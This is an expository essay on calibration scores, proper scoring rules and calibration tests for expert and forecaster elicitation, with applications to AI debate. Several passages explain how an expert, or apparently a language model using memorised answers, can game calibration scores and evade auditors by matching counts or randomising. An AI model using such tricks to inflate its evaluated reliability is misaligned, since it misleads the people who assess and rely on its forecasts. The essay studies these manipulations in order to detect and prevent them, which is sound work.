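Under the calibration score, an expert who knows the true values exactly gets less weight the more of that knowledge she reveals. If she gives each true value as her median, all ten fall in the interval just below the median. The counts are then 0, 10, 0, 0, and her calibration score is about 0.001.

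An expert who games the score can raise her weight as much as she wants. She places three quantiles close together around each true value, shifting them slightly so that the true values land in the intervals she has chosen. Her medians are all nearly right, and any true value outside her outer quantiles is only just outside. With a gap of 0.001 between neighbouring quantiles on a scale from 0 to 1, her information score is about 5.3. The product of her calibration and information scores is about 4.4, or 44 times that of the honest expert who states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Smaller gaps would raise the product further.

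An information score of 5.3 would attract attention, since the highest among Hanea and Nane's 322 experts was 3.81. She could avoid this by giving ranges of ordinary width and using her knowledge only to control the counts. Her expected weight would then be roughly double that of an honest expert whose ranges are equally wide, and none of her answers would look odd. A human expert could do this with leaked answers, and a language model could do it with memorised ones.

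### What a reader would notice

The expert who knows nothing is easy to catch if somebody reads her answers. On four questions her median is 97%, and on four others it is 3%, with no reason for the difference. This fits the claim in *Building on Foundations* that gaming would be easy to spot.

The usual procedure also gives people a chance to spot gaming. Hanea and Nane say that when the answers to the seed questions are already on record, the expert should work through the questions with a facilitator, in person or by video call. A facilitator would ask why she thinks 97% of children went unvaccinated.

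A program that only counts true values in intervals would not detect the count matcher. A common robustness check, in which the analyst removes seed questions one at a time and recalculates the scores, would not detect her either. Cooke found that with ten questions, this check often changes a pool's calibration score by a factor of two or three, and *Building on Foundations* gives the same figure for individual experts. The count matcher's score drops from 0.83 to 0.71 at worst, so she would look unusually reliable.

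*A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* (Taylor, 2020) describes a similar trick for time series, which lets a forecaster pass the standard calibration tests on any data. In each period she draws a random number u between 0 and 1, then states a probability of u that the next value will be impossibly low and 1 − u that it will be impossibly high. The actual value always falls in between, so the probability she gave to values at or below it is always u. The tests use only these probabilities, and hers are indistinguishable from those of an ideal forecaster. In simulations with 100 forecasts per series, a standard test rejected her about 5% of the time, the same as a forecaster who used the true model.

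Taylor concedes that inspecting the forecasts would probably expose her. But he points out that people often skip this step, and that it is impractical when there are many methods or series to compare. An analyst who scores thousands of answers from AI systems would have the same problem.

Taylor's remedy is to check whether a forecaster's errors are related to her own forecasts. The actual value is always below the strategic forecaster's median when that median is very high, and always above it when it is very low. He therefore adds the median to the regression behind the standard test. With 100 forecasts per series, the new test rejected the strategic forecaster every time and the true model in about 6% to 7% of series.

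Taylor's new test is unreliable with only ten forecasts. It caught the strategic forecaster in about 93% of series but also rejected the true model in 32% or 65%, depending on the data. These false rejections are too frequent for anyone to use the test to accuse an expert of gaming the score after a typical ten-question study. Taylor also says it would be too bold to claim that no other strategy could beat it.

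When the questions share a scale, a simpler count may be enough. The expert with the table of absurd quantiles has a median above the middle of the scale on five questions, and all five true values are below her median. On the other five, her median is below the middle of the scale, and all five true values are above her median. For an honest expert, each true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, so the chance of this pattern is 1 in 1,024.

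A weaker version of the pattern is not evidence of cheating, because sincere experts who exaggerate also give medians that are too extreme. The count would also miss someone who knows the answers, since her medians are close to the true values.

### A fit that is too good

An expert who knows the answers still looks suspicious because her counts are so regular. An honest, perfectly calibrated expert gets the best counts, 1, 4, 4, 1, in about 2.6% of ten-question tests, and gets 1, 9, 9, 1 in about 2.6% of twenty-question tests.

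One perfect test is therefore weak evidence of gaming. In a panel of twenty honest, perfectly calibrated experts, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets a perfect result by luck. Repeated perfect results are much stronger evidence, because such an expert has only about a 0.07% chance of getting two in a row and about a 0.002% chance of getting three. A perfect result on a single long test is also stronger evidence, since the same expert would get exactly 5, 45, 45, 5 on a hundred questions only about 0.3% of the time.

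The count matcher could easily evade an auditor who looked only for perfect counts by aiming on some tests for 1, 5, 3, 1, which scores 0.71, or for 1, 5, 4, 0, which scores 0.68. Averaging the calibration scores over many tests works better. Over ten tests of ten questions, an honest expert's average has a standard deviation of about 0.07 and will exceed 0.60 only about 1% of the time. Someone who always matches the counts averages 0.83. The less conspicuous version of this strategy, with an expected score of 0.63, would exceed 0.60 about two times in three.

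These probabilities assume that the questions are independent. If the questions ask for shares of a fixed total, a higher share than expected in one place means lower shares elsewhere, so an honest expert's counts can be more regular than they would be with independent questions. An auditor should rule out this explanation before accusing anyone.

The bigger limitation is that an expert can avoid a suspiciously good fit by adding randomness, as Taylor's forecaster does. For each question, she draws one of the four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, then states the quantiles from the table that put the true value in that interval. Her counts now vary exactly as an honest expert's do, so no test that uses only the counts can tell them apart. She loses her calibration advantage, and her expected score falls back to 0.44. But she keeps her informative-looking ranges, so her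 expected product is still about 7.5 times that of the honest expert who states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

An auditor therefore needs to check both how good the fit is and how the answers relate to the true values. The first check needs more data than a human panel usually provides, but it would be practical with an AI debater, which could answer hundreds of seed questions. The two checks together would still miss an expert who knows the answers, gives sensible medians and randomises her counts. To catch her, the analyst would need new questions whose answers she could not have seen.

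### Whether human experts have done this

There is little evidence that human experts game the calibration score. The one case that Cooke and his colleagues suspected involved tilting the study's result rather than raising one's score.

Experts in these studies could work out how to game the score. Hanea and Nane recommend giving them a briefing document that explains how the analyst will evaluate their answers and, in remote studies, holding a call beforehand to cover the scoring and the weights.

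Their results suggest that few experts take advantage of this. Most experts in the older studies had calibration scores below 0.05, so they cannot have matched the counts.

*Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores for Testing Experts’ Statistical Accuracy* (Nane and Cooke, 2023) reports that for 70 of 526 experts, exactly half of the true values fell above the expert's medians and half below. Anyone who matches the best counts on an even number of questions has such a split, so at most 70 of the experts with an even number of questions can have matched them. Most of these probably did not, because an honest expert with ten questions gets an even split about a quarter of the time by luck.

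Nane and Cooke also observe that underconfidence is rare among experts, while overconfidence is common. This shows that few experts widen their ranges to protect their calibration scores, but it is weak evidence about gaming in general, because widening gains an expert little. A selfish expert who distorted all her answers in the same way would usually narrow her ranges a little, and would look like the many experts who are sincerely overconfident. Most real experts give ranges much too narrow for this to be a sensible strategy, since a calibration score below 0.05 lowers their weight far more than the added information raises it.

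The rarity of underconfidence is also a weak reason to trust a new score. Nane and Cooke propose a calibration test based on the continuous ranked probability score, which uses the whole stated distribution, not just three quantiles. Their test cannot detect underconfidence. An expert whose median always equals the true value scores better than one whose distributions are correct. They consider this a minor drawback because experts are seldom underconfident. But the experts observed so far gained nothing from being underconfident, and they might answer differently if it raised their scores.

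The same caution applies to the whole human record, because many of these experts had little to gain from more weight. Apparently no one has published an experiment testing whether experts start to match counts when they are paid for high scores in the classical model.

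## Scoring each answer separately

Count matching works because the calibration score depends only on totals, so an error on one question can cancel an error on another. An analyst can stop this by scoring each answer separately and averaging the scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a sum of proper scores is itself proper. If honesty gives the best expected score on every question, it also gives the best expected average.

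This is true for any number of questions, even one. It also holds when the questions share a cause, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The expert who answered about ten regions hit by one national event no longer has a reason to misplace her medians.

Some authors write scores as rewards and others as penalties (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Here every score is a penalty, so lower is better. The worked figures below follow from the definitions unless a source is cited.

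### Yes-or-no events

Besides the Brier score, defined earlier, the main rule for events is the logarithmic score. An expert who gives an event probability r pays −ln r if it happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is q, misreporting adds this much to her expected penalty:

- Brier: (r − q)²
- logarithmic: q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))

The second expression is the relative information from the calibration statistic, now applied to a single belief.

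| She believes | She says | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 0.0025 | 0.0054 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.16 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

The two rules differ most on rare events. The Brier score hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, although the difference may matter a great deal to a risk analyst. The logarithmic score distinguishes them, but one confident mistake can permanently ruin an expert's record.

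Both rules penalize small lies only slightly. If an expert who wants to push the study's result upwards reports 65% when she believes 60%, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0025. Luck can easily hide the difference. If she says 70% instead of 60% on ten independent questions, she still has a 38% chance of a better Brier score than an honest colleague with the same beliefs.

### Adjustments that break the guarantee

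Analysts sometimes make a proper rule improper by adjusting it to be gentler or easier to explain. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give an example from FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge. The organisers capped the logarithmic penalty at 10 to avoid infinite scores. With that cap, a forecaster who believes an event has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance gets a better expected score by reporting zero.

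Until its 2018/2019 edition, FluSight also used a "multibin" score, which gave credit for probability placed on categories near the correct one. This score has a much worse effect. Suppose a flu season can be mild, moderate or severe, and the rule gives full credit for neighbouring categories. A forecaster who thinks all three are equally likely can claim to be certain of a moderate season and receive no penalty whatever happens. If she reports her true beliefs, her expected penalty is 0.27.

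Gneiting and Raftery measured the effect of improper rules on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve around the average of five weather simulations, and they varied its width. The simulations were overconfident, with typical errors about 1.55 times as large as their spread suggested. Four proper scores gave their best values when the bell curve was between 1.62 and 2.41 times as wide as the raw spread. Two improper scores, which rewarded probability placed on or near the observed value, gave their best values at 0.05 and 0.02 times the spread, so a forecaster who optimised either would have claimed near certainty.

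### Quantiles and intervals

For quantiles, the basic rule is the pinball score. If an expert states r as her quantile at level τ, and the true value is x, she pays

τ(x − r) if x is above r, and (1 − τ)(r − x) if x is below r.

For a 5% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the true value falls below her reported value r, and 0.05 for each unit by which it exceeds r. Honesty minimizes her expected penalty. If she raises r by a tiny amount, the penalty rises by (1 − τ) times that amount when the true value is below r, and falls by τ times that amount when it is above. On average, the two effects balance exactly when she thinks the chance of a value below r is τ. If she moves r away from her true quantile, her expected penalty increases by the area between her cumulative probability curve and the level τ over the distance she moved. For a quantity she considers uniform between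 0 and 1, this is half the squared distance.

The interval score combines two of these penalties. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, she pays

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u,

and just the width u − l if the interval contains x. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval costs 20.

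If the quantity is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected score is the width plus 10 × [l² + (1 − u)²]:

| Stated 90% interval | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 (honest) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.80 | 9.81 |

The interval from 0 to 0.90 also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, but it scores worse than the honest one because its ends are the wrong quantiles. The last row shows the kind of answer a count matcher gives when she needs a miss, and her penalty is about ten times the honest score.

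The interval score does not depend on the median, however, and the count matcher's medians were as absurd as her ranges. An analyst who collects three quantiles should score all three, which the weighted interval score does. It is twice the average pinball penalty across all the levels. Suppose the count matcher from the earlier ten-question example thinks every value between 0.03 and 0.97 is equally likely. Her answers then have an expected weighted interval score of 0.248, compared with 0.108 for honest quantiles and 0.186 for the less conspicuous version with only two absurd answers out of ten.

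These rules also reward knowledge better than the calibration score does. An expert who knows the answer can give it for all three quantiles and receive no penalty, whereas the calibration score gave her about 0.001 for ten exact medians. Leaked or memorised answers score just as well, so the analyst still needs fresh questions.

Item-level scores also catch intervals that are right only on average. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series in which the next value was sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts:

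| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest intervals with the right overall coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method ranks first when judged by coverage and average width. Its average width is small because it shrinks the interval to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict, at the expense of missing that value. The interval score correctly ranks the true quantiles first.

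### Letting the forecaster choose the level

Nane and Cooke object that the interval score, where lower is better, rewards narrow intervals too much. Their example uses the same uniform quantity. An honest 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95, an honest 80% interval 0.90, and a 2% interval from 0.49 to 0.51 has 0.51. An expert who gives the single point 0.5 and claims a 40% chance of hitting it has an expected score of 0.833, which is still better than that of the honest 90% interval.

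The arithmetic is right, but in each comparison the forecaster changes the level as well as the interval. The miss penalty 2/α depends on the level, so she is choosing a rule that penalizes misses less. If the analyst fixes the level at 90%, the expected score is 4.82 for the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 and 5.00 for the single point.

Forecasting competitions do fix the levels in advance. According to Bracher and colleagues, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States, asked every team for a median and the same eleven intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) also sets all its levels in advance.

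The counterexample still matters for designing AI debate formats, because a debater that can choose its own confidence level should not be scored with a plain interval score. Multiplying the score by α/2 does not help, because the debater then minimizes its penalty by giving an enormous interval with a claimed probability of nearly 100%.

### Whole distributions

If the expert gives a full distribution, the analyst can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(z) be her stated probability that the quantity is at most z. For every possible threshold z, the statement "the true value is at most z" is a yes-or-no event with a Brier score, and the CRPS adds these up:

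CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz

where 1{z ≥ x} is 1 if z is at least the true value x and 0 otherwise. If her real belief is G, misreporting costs ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. For a quantity that is uniform between 0 and 1, the honest distribution expects 0.167. One that is uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 expects 0.197, and certainty that the value is 0.5 expects 0.25.

The weighted interval score is close to the CRPS when it uses many evenly spaced quantile levels. An analyst who has only three quantiles can therefore use the weighted interval score without guessing the rest of the distribution.

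The logarithmic score also works for whole distributions, using the density the forecaster gave to the true value instead of a probability. It can fail when the true values come from a limited set of values, such as whole numbers. A forecaster can then put tall, thin spikes of density on those numbers and get an excellent score. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting challenge.

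The CRPS and the logarithmic score can also rank honest forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the other has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does better on the logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69) because it gave 190 slightly more probability. The second does better on the weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles were closer to 190. The second would probably have been more useful to a hospital planning beds. The logarithmic score is the better choice when very low probabilities matter most.

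### The badly calibrated rain forecaster

Cooke's main objection to scoring answers separately is that honesty and quality are different things. He illustrates it with the two rain forecasters from his reply to Clemen. In Nane and Cooke's version, each makes 1,000 forecasts, 100 at each of ten probabilities. The table gives the number of wet days in each hundred:

| Stated chance of rain | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
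|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Expert 1 is perfectly calibrated. Expert 2 gave a 45% chance of rain a hundred times, and it rained on one of those occasions. Yet Expert 2 has the better Brier score, 0.088 against 0.168, where lower is better (Nane and Cooke use the doubled version, which gives 0.18 and 0.34). Expert 2 also has the better logarithmic score, 0.32 against 0.50.

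Nane and Cooke split each Brier score into a part due to miscalibration and a part that would remain if the forecaster relabelled her probabilities correctly. The parts are 0 and 0.168 for Expert 1, and 0.078 and 0.010 for Expert 2. Expert 2 makes up for her poor calibration by separating wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. If it rained on 17 and 83 days per hundred instead of 1 and 99, the two experts would have equal Brier scores, and nobody could tell from the scores that only one of them was calibrated. Nane and Cooke say this makes it hard to explain to experts and clients what the scores mean.

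The complaint about explanation is fair, but a simple example suggests that the score doesn't rank the wrong expert first. Suppose a street market can put up a rain cover for €30 and loses €100 if it rains on uncovered stalls. It should put up the cover when the chance of rain is above 30%. Both experts give a chance above 30% on 700 days, so the covers cost €21,000 either way. Rain falls on uncovered stalls on 45 days if the market follows Expert 1, and on only three if it follows Expert 2. The total cost is €25,500 with him and €21,300 with her, even though the market takes her numbers at face value.

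The price of the cover matters little here. Expert 2 states each probability as often as Expert 1 does, so the market covers the same number of days with either expert. But for every threshold between 5% and 95%, the market goes without cover on fewer wet days with Expert 2. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses in simple decisions like the market's, and different rules weight the thresholds differently. So every such score, not just the Brier score, ranks Expert 2 at least as high as Expert 1.

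Her poor calibration does cost the market money. If the market learned to read her low numbers as 1% and her high ones as 99%, it would put up the cover on only 500 days and spend €15,500. No relabelling would improve Expert 1's forecasts. An analyst could use her record to correct her forecasts this way, but would need far more data than ten seed questions. Without the correction, someone who needs the probability itself, for instance to estimate losses on the "45%" days, would expect 45 wet days and get one.

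Cooke's objection is stronger if the bad expert is overconfident, which is the common failing among real experts. Suppose half of all days are wet. One forecaster always says 50%. Another says 5% on half the days, when it actually rains 27% of the time, and 95% on the rest, when it rains 73% of the time. The overconfident forecaster has the slightly better Brier score, 0.246 against 0.250. But if the cover costs only €10, the market should put it up whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, so it would leave the stalls uncovered on the days she says 5%. Over 1,000 days, following her forecasts would cost the market €18,500, compared with €10,000 for following the forecaster who always says 50%.

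The logarithmic score ranks the two forecasters correctly in this case, giving 0.85 to the overconfident one and 0.69 to the other. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0% and 100%, where overconfidence does the most damage. A study of rare disasters should therefore not rely on the Brier score alone. Whatever rule sets the weights, the analyst can publish a separate calibration check so that users know whether to take the numbers literally.

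### Questions on different scales

The interval score and the CRPS have the same units as the quantity being estimated, so changing metres to centimetres multiplies both by 100. (Nane and Cooke give a factor of 10,000 for the CRPS, but it scales linearly with the quantity.) Averaging raw scores over a panel's seed questions can therefore be meaningless. A question about annual deaths, with answers in the thousands, would dominate the average over one about a vaccination rate between 0 and 1.

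Even when every question uses the same unit, the CRPS gives more weight to questions with more uncertainty, as Bolin and Wallin (2019) show in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. If the standard deviation is 0.1 on one question and 1 on another, the same relative mistake is penalized ten times as much on the second. Honesty is still best on both, but the ranking of experts depends mostly on the second. Analysts sometimes want this. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease counts by county, treating every county alike would give too much importance to people in small counties.

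The analyst can safely divide each question's score by a number she fixed before anyone answered, such as the width of a plausible range. The range that Excalibur builds is unsafe, because an expert could widen it with one extreme answer and so shrink the penalties on that question. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which divide a forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecast, are generally improper because the reference's score also depends on the outcomes.

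For positive quantities, the analyst can also apply the pinball score to the logarithms of the answer and the true value. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the pinball score stays proper under any increasing transformation. With logarithms, an answer that is twice the true value receives the same penalty whether the quantity is a few deaths or a million.

Bolin and Wallin's own solution is the scaled CRPS. In penalty form it is

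E|X − x| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the expert's distribution and E is the average over such draws. The first term divides the typical error by the spread she stated, so large errors cost less if she admitted to being unsure. The second term charges her for that spread. The rule is proper, and small relative mistakes cost the same on every scale. But it has no lower limit. An expert who knows one answer exactly can make her spread as small as she likes and gain more on that question than she could lose on all the others. The plain CRPS never goes below zero, so it does not have this problem.

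### A score without units, and how to game it

Nane and Cooke remove the units in a different way in the calibration test mentioned earlier. They replace the true value with its position in the expert's distribution, v = F(x), which is 0.5 if the true value equals her median. The CRPS then becomes

1/3 − v + v²

which ranges from 1/12 at the median to 1/3 at either extreme. To test calibration over a set of questions, they add up (2v − 1)² and compare the total with its exact distribution for a perfectly calibrated expert. This avoids the chi-square approximation.

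This score is not proper, as Nane and Cooke acknowledge in a note that credits discussions with Bracher. Bolin and Wallin explain that a score completely unaffected by scale must ignore how narrow the forecast is. Because wide forecasts are not penalized, the best strategy is to give enormous ranges, which keep v near 0.5. Suppose an expert believes that ten quantities are uniform between 0 and 1. If she states distributions that are uniform from −1 to 2, every true value lands in the middle third. Her calibration score on Nane and Cooke's test is then above 0.99 every time, while an honest expert averages 0.5.

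The test also doesn't measure the direction of errors. If all ten true values are above an expert's medians, the total is the same as if half of them were equally far below. With all ten above, the classical calibration score would be about 0.003 or less.

Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy*, confirmed both weaknesses with simulated experts. They compared this test with four others, including the classical chi-square test, on series of 5 to 50 questions. It was the most sensitive of the five to overconfidence, but it missed consistent over- or underestimation and scored underconfident experts better than accurate ones. In 49 studies of real experts, those who did well on the test were seldom strongly biased in one direction, so its failure to detect such bias has probably done little harm so far.

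The result also depends on how the analyst fills in the distribution between and beyond the three stated quantiles. Rongen and colleagues found that 32% of the experts scored above 0.05 when they spread probability evenly within each interval, and 18% when they fitted a smooth curve. The classical calibration score uses only the interval counts, so it was the same either way, with 27% of the experts above 0.05.

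Nane and Cooke suggest multiplying the new score by the information score. This would discourage very wide ranges but bring back the ways of gaming the information score. In their data, pools weighted by the new score alone had a median classical calibration score of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for equal weights and 0.55 for classical weights with an optimised cut-off. The comparison favours the classical weights because Nane and Cooke tuned them on the same questions and measure.

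### The rules compared

| Rule | What it elicits | What it resists | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Probability of an event | Count matching; exaggeration | Differences between very small probabilities; calibration as a separate quality |
| Logarithmic | Probability of an event, or a density | Count matching; false certainty | How close a wrong answer was; for densities, spikes on a short list of possible values distort it |
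| Pinball | One quantile at a preset level | Count matching; shifted quantiles | The rest of the distribution |
| Interval score | Two outer quantiles at a preset level | Deliberate misses; ranges too wide or too narrow | The median; results at different levels are not comparable |
| Weighted interval score | Several preset quantiles | The same, plus absurd medians | The distribution between the quantiles; relative error across scales |
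| CRPS | A whole distribution | Count matching; false precision | Relative error across scales |
| Scaled CRPS | A whole distribution | Dominance by the most uncertain questions | Absolute size of errors; one known answer can outweigh all the others |
| Nane and Cooke's scale-invariant score | No honest answer in particular, since it is improper | Overconfidence; changes of unit | Width of the ranges; consistent over- or underestimation |

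## Calibration tests for forecasts made one after another

In a long debate record or a running tournament, forecasters usually learn each answer before they give the next forecast. This removes one problem with the calibration score. The expert who estimated ten regional vaccination rates could not tell which way a national event had moved them, so honest answers could earn her a bad score. If she learns the first region's rate before estimating the second, she can revise her quantiles. If her beliefs are right, each answer then has chances of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of falling in the four ranges her quantiles define, whatever the earlier answers were, and her results behave like those of independent questions.

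Feedback also makes gaming easier. Suppose an expert answers eight of ten questions honestly, looks at her counts, and uses her last two answers to correct them. If she can control where those two true values fall, as the count matcher could, her expected calibration score is 0.66, compared with 0.44 if she answers all ten honestly.

Most of the theory concerns yes-or-no events. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, and likewise for every other number she uses. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between each number she uses and the share of the events she gave that number that happened, weighted by how often she used it. Lower is better, unlike with the calibration score. Figures below without a source follow from the definitions.

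### Passing without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever she says less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every probability she uses is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. They proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring her probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, on any sufficiently long sequence. She can do this without knowing anything about the weather, even if Nature knows her method, as long as it doesn't know her next random draw.

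Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, lists several other proofs. A simplified method shows the idea. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and for each one she keeps a balance, which is the number of rainy days so far minus the number she predicted, counting only the days she gave that forecast. The balance for 0% cannot be negative and the balance for 100% cannot be positive, so two neighbouring forecasts must exist where the lower one has a balance of zero or more and the higher one has a balance of zero or less. She picks between these two at random, favouring the one whose balance is closer to zero.

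Suppose it has rained on two more days than she predicted among her 40% days, and on one fewer among her 50% days. The squares of these two balances add up to 5. She now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The expected sum becomes 5.42 if it rains and 5.35 if it stays dry, so Nature's choice hardly matters. If she had said 40% without randomizing, Nature could have raised the sum to 7.76 by making it rain.

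The same thing happens every day, because the random choice cancels the part of the change that depends on the weather. The balances grow slowly compared with the number of days, except for growth caused by rounding, which she can reduce by using a finer scale.

The trick works only over a long series of forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Foster and Vohra's algorithm has an average error of order N^(−1/3) after N forecasts. Ignoring the constant, that is 0.37 after 20 forecasts and 0.10 after 1,000.

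Passing the test does not make her forecasts useful. If it rains every other day and her method keeps her near 50%, an item-level proper rule would distinguish her from someone who noticed the pattern. Her Brier score would be about 0.25, while theirs would be 0.

### Other tests of a single forecaster

A cleverer test does not necessarily solve the problem. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* cites nine papers from 1998 to 2009 showing that ignorant forecasters can pass whole classes of tests by forecasting strategically.

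Sandroni's 2003 version covers tests that end at a fixed time. Suppose a test passes anyone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Treat the test as a game between the forecaster, who wins by passing, and Nature, which chooses the random process that generates the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the process, she could pass at least 95% of the time by reporting its probabilities. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that she has a single randomised strategy that passes about 95% of the time against every process, so she doesn't need to know which one she faces.

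Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to tests with no fixed end, provided that a rejection on any date depends only on predictions up to that date. The economist Stewart points out that such results usually assume a true expert can pass the test whatever the true process is. Without this assumption, the forecaster would have no guaranteed reply to some of Nature's strategies, and the minimax argument would fail.

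The ignorant forecaster also has to know which tests the analyst might use. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows a countable list of calibration tests can pass them all at once, so keeping the choice of test secret may not stop her. If the list contains every test that a computer could run, though, no computer could run her forecasting method. The theorems prove that a strategy exists, but they don't show that anyone could find it with little computation.

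An analyst who knows something about the process can avoid the impossibility. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the analyst has prior beliefs about the process and accepts that true experts will fail with a small probability under those beliefs. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) consider only theories whose parameters one can learn from data. Their test requires the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. It passes experts who know the process, and ignorant ones cannot manipulate it. Neither solution fits a debate record on miscellaneous claims very well, since the analyst may have little idea what kind of process produced the answers.

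### Comparing two forecasters

A judge can compare the two forecasters in a debate. *On comparison of expert* (2017) says that researchers on expert testing had almost entirely ignored comparisons, except for work by Al-Najjar and Weinstein and by Feinberg and Stewart.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, compare two forecasters with a test that works like a reputation. The judge can start with even odds on the two. After each outcome, she multiplies the first forecaster's odds by the probability the first gave that outcome, divided by the probability the second gave it. If the first said 70% and the second said 50%, she multiplies the first forecaster's odds by 1.4 if the event happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't.

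If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, an ignorant rival's odds stay the same on average at each step, even if he chooses his numbers at random, so the chance that he ever leads by 20 to 1 is at most 5%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that a test of this kind can identify the informed forecaster with any desired precision in a fixed time. The judge needs no prior knowledge of the process. She can't separate two forecasters who say almost the same thing, but then it matters little which one she trusts.

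The logarithm of the odds is the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores. A judge who compares two debaters by logarithmic score is therefore already running this type of test.

Comparison with an informed rival can expose a forecaster who would pass a test of her forecasts alone. Suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%. Someone who knows only this, and always says 50%, is right about the process as a whole, so a test of her forecasts alone has no reason to fail her. A rival who sees the coin toss says 10% or 90% each day and can expect a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 over her after about eight days. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that a random choice between processes amounts to one averaged process unless someone knows which process came up, which makes the two distinct.

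The judge needs more data when the difference in knowledge is smaller. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster knows this while the other always says 50%. The informed forecaster needs about 36 questions on average to lead by 20 to 1. The uninformed forecaster is ahead 35% of the time after ten questions and 23% of the time after twenty.

The larger limitation for debates is that the theorem requires one forecaster to know the truth. Two AI debaters might each know only part of it, or both might know nothing. The odds would still favour one of them, and a judge could mistake the less ignorant of two poor forecasters for an expert. A debater who speaks second can also copy the first one's number, so both should submit their forecasts before seeing each other's.

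Feinberg and Stewart's test, also from 2008, checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If the first of two forecasters is the true expert, it should rain on about 70% of the days when the first says 70% and the second says 40%. A true expert passes whatever the others do, and a false expert tested alongside a true one fails for all but a small set of true processes. The set is small in a topological sense, so it might still include processes that the judge considers likely. A similar test prevents several false experts from all manipulating it at once when no true expert is present, but it also fails some true experts. Checking every combination also requires far more data than a short panel provides. Two debaters who each use eleven different probabilities can produce 121 combinations, most of which would never occur in a record of twenty questions.

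### Why calibration errors reward misreporting

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities may still get a lower calibration error by misreporting them. In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, then a certain "no", then a certain "yes". An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over ten blocks, the tosses will rarely split exactly five to five, so her expected ECE is 0.041.

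A strategic forecaster also says 50% for each toss. If the toss comes up yes, she then says 50% for the certain "no", and if it comes up no, she says 50% for the certain "yes". Exactly half of the events she forecasts at 50% therefore happen, and her ECE is zero. But her Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, because she has hidden what she knew about ten of the thirty events.

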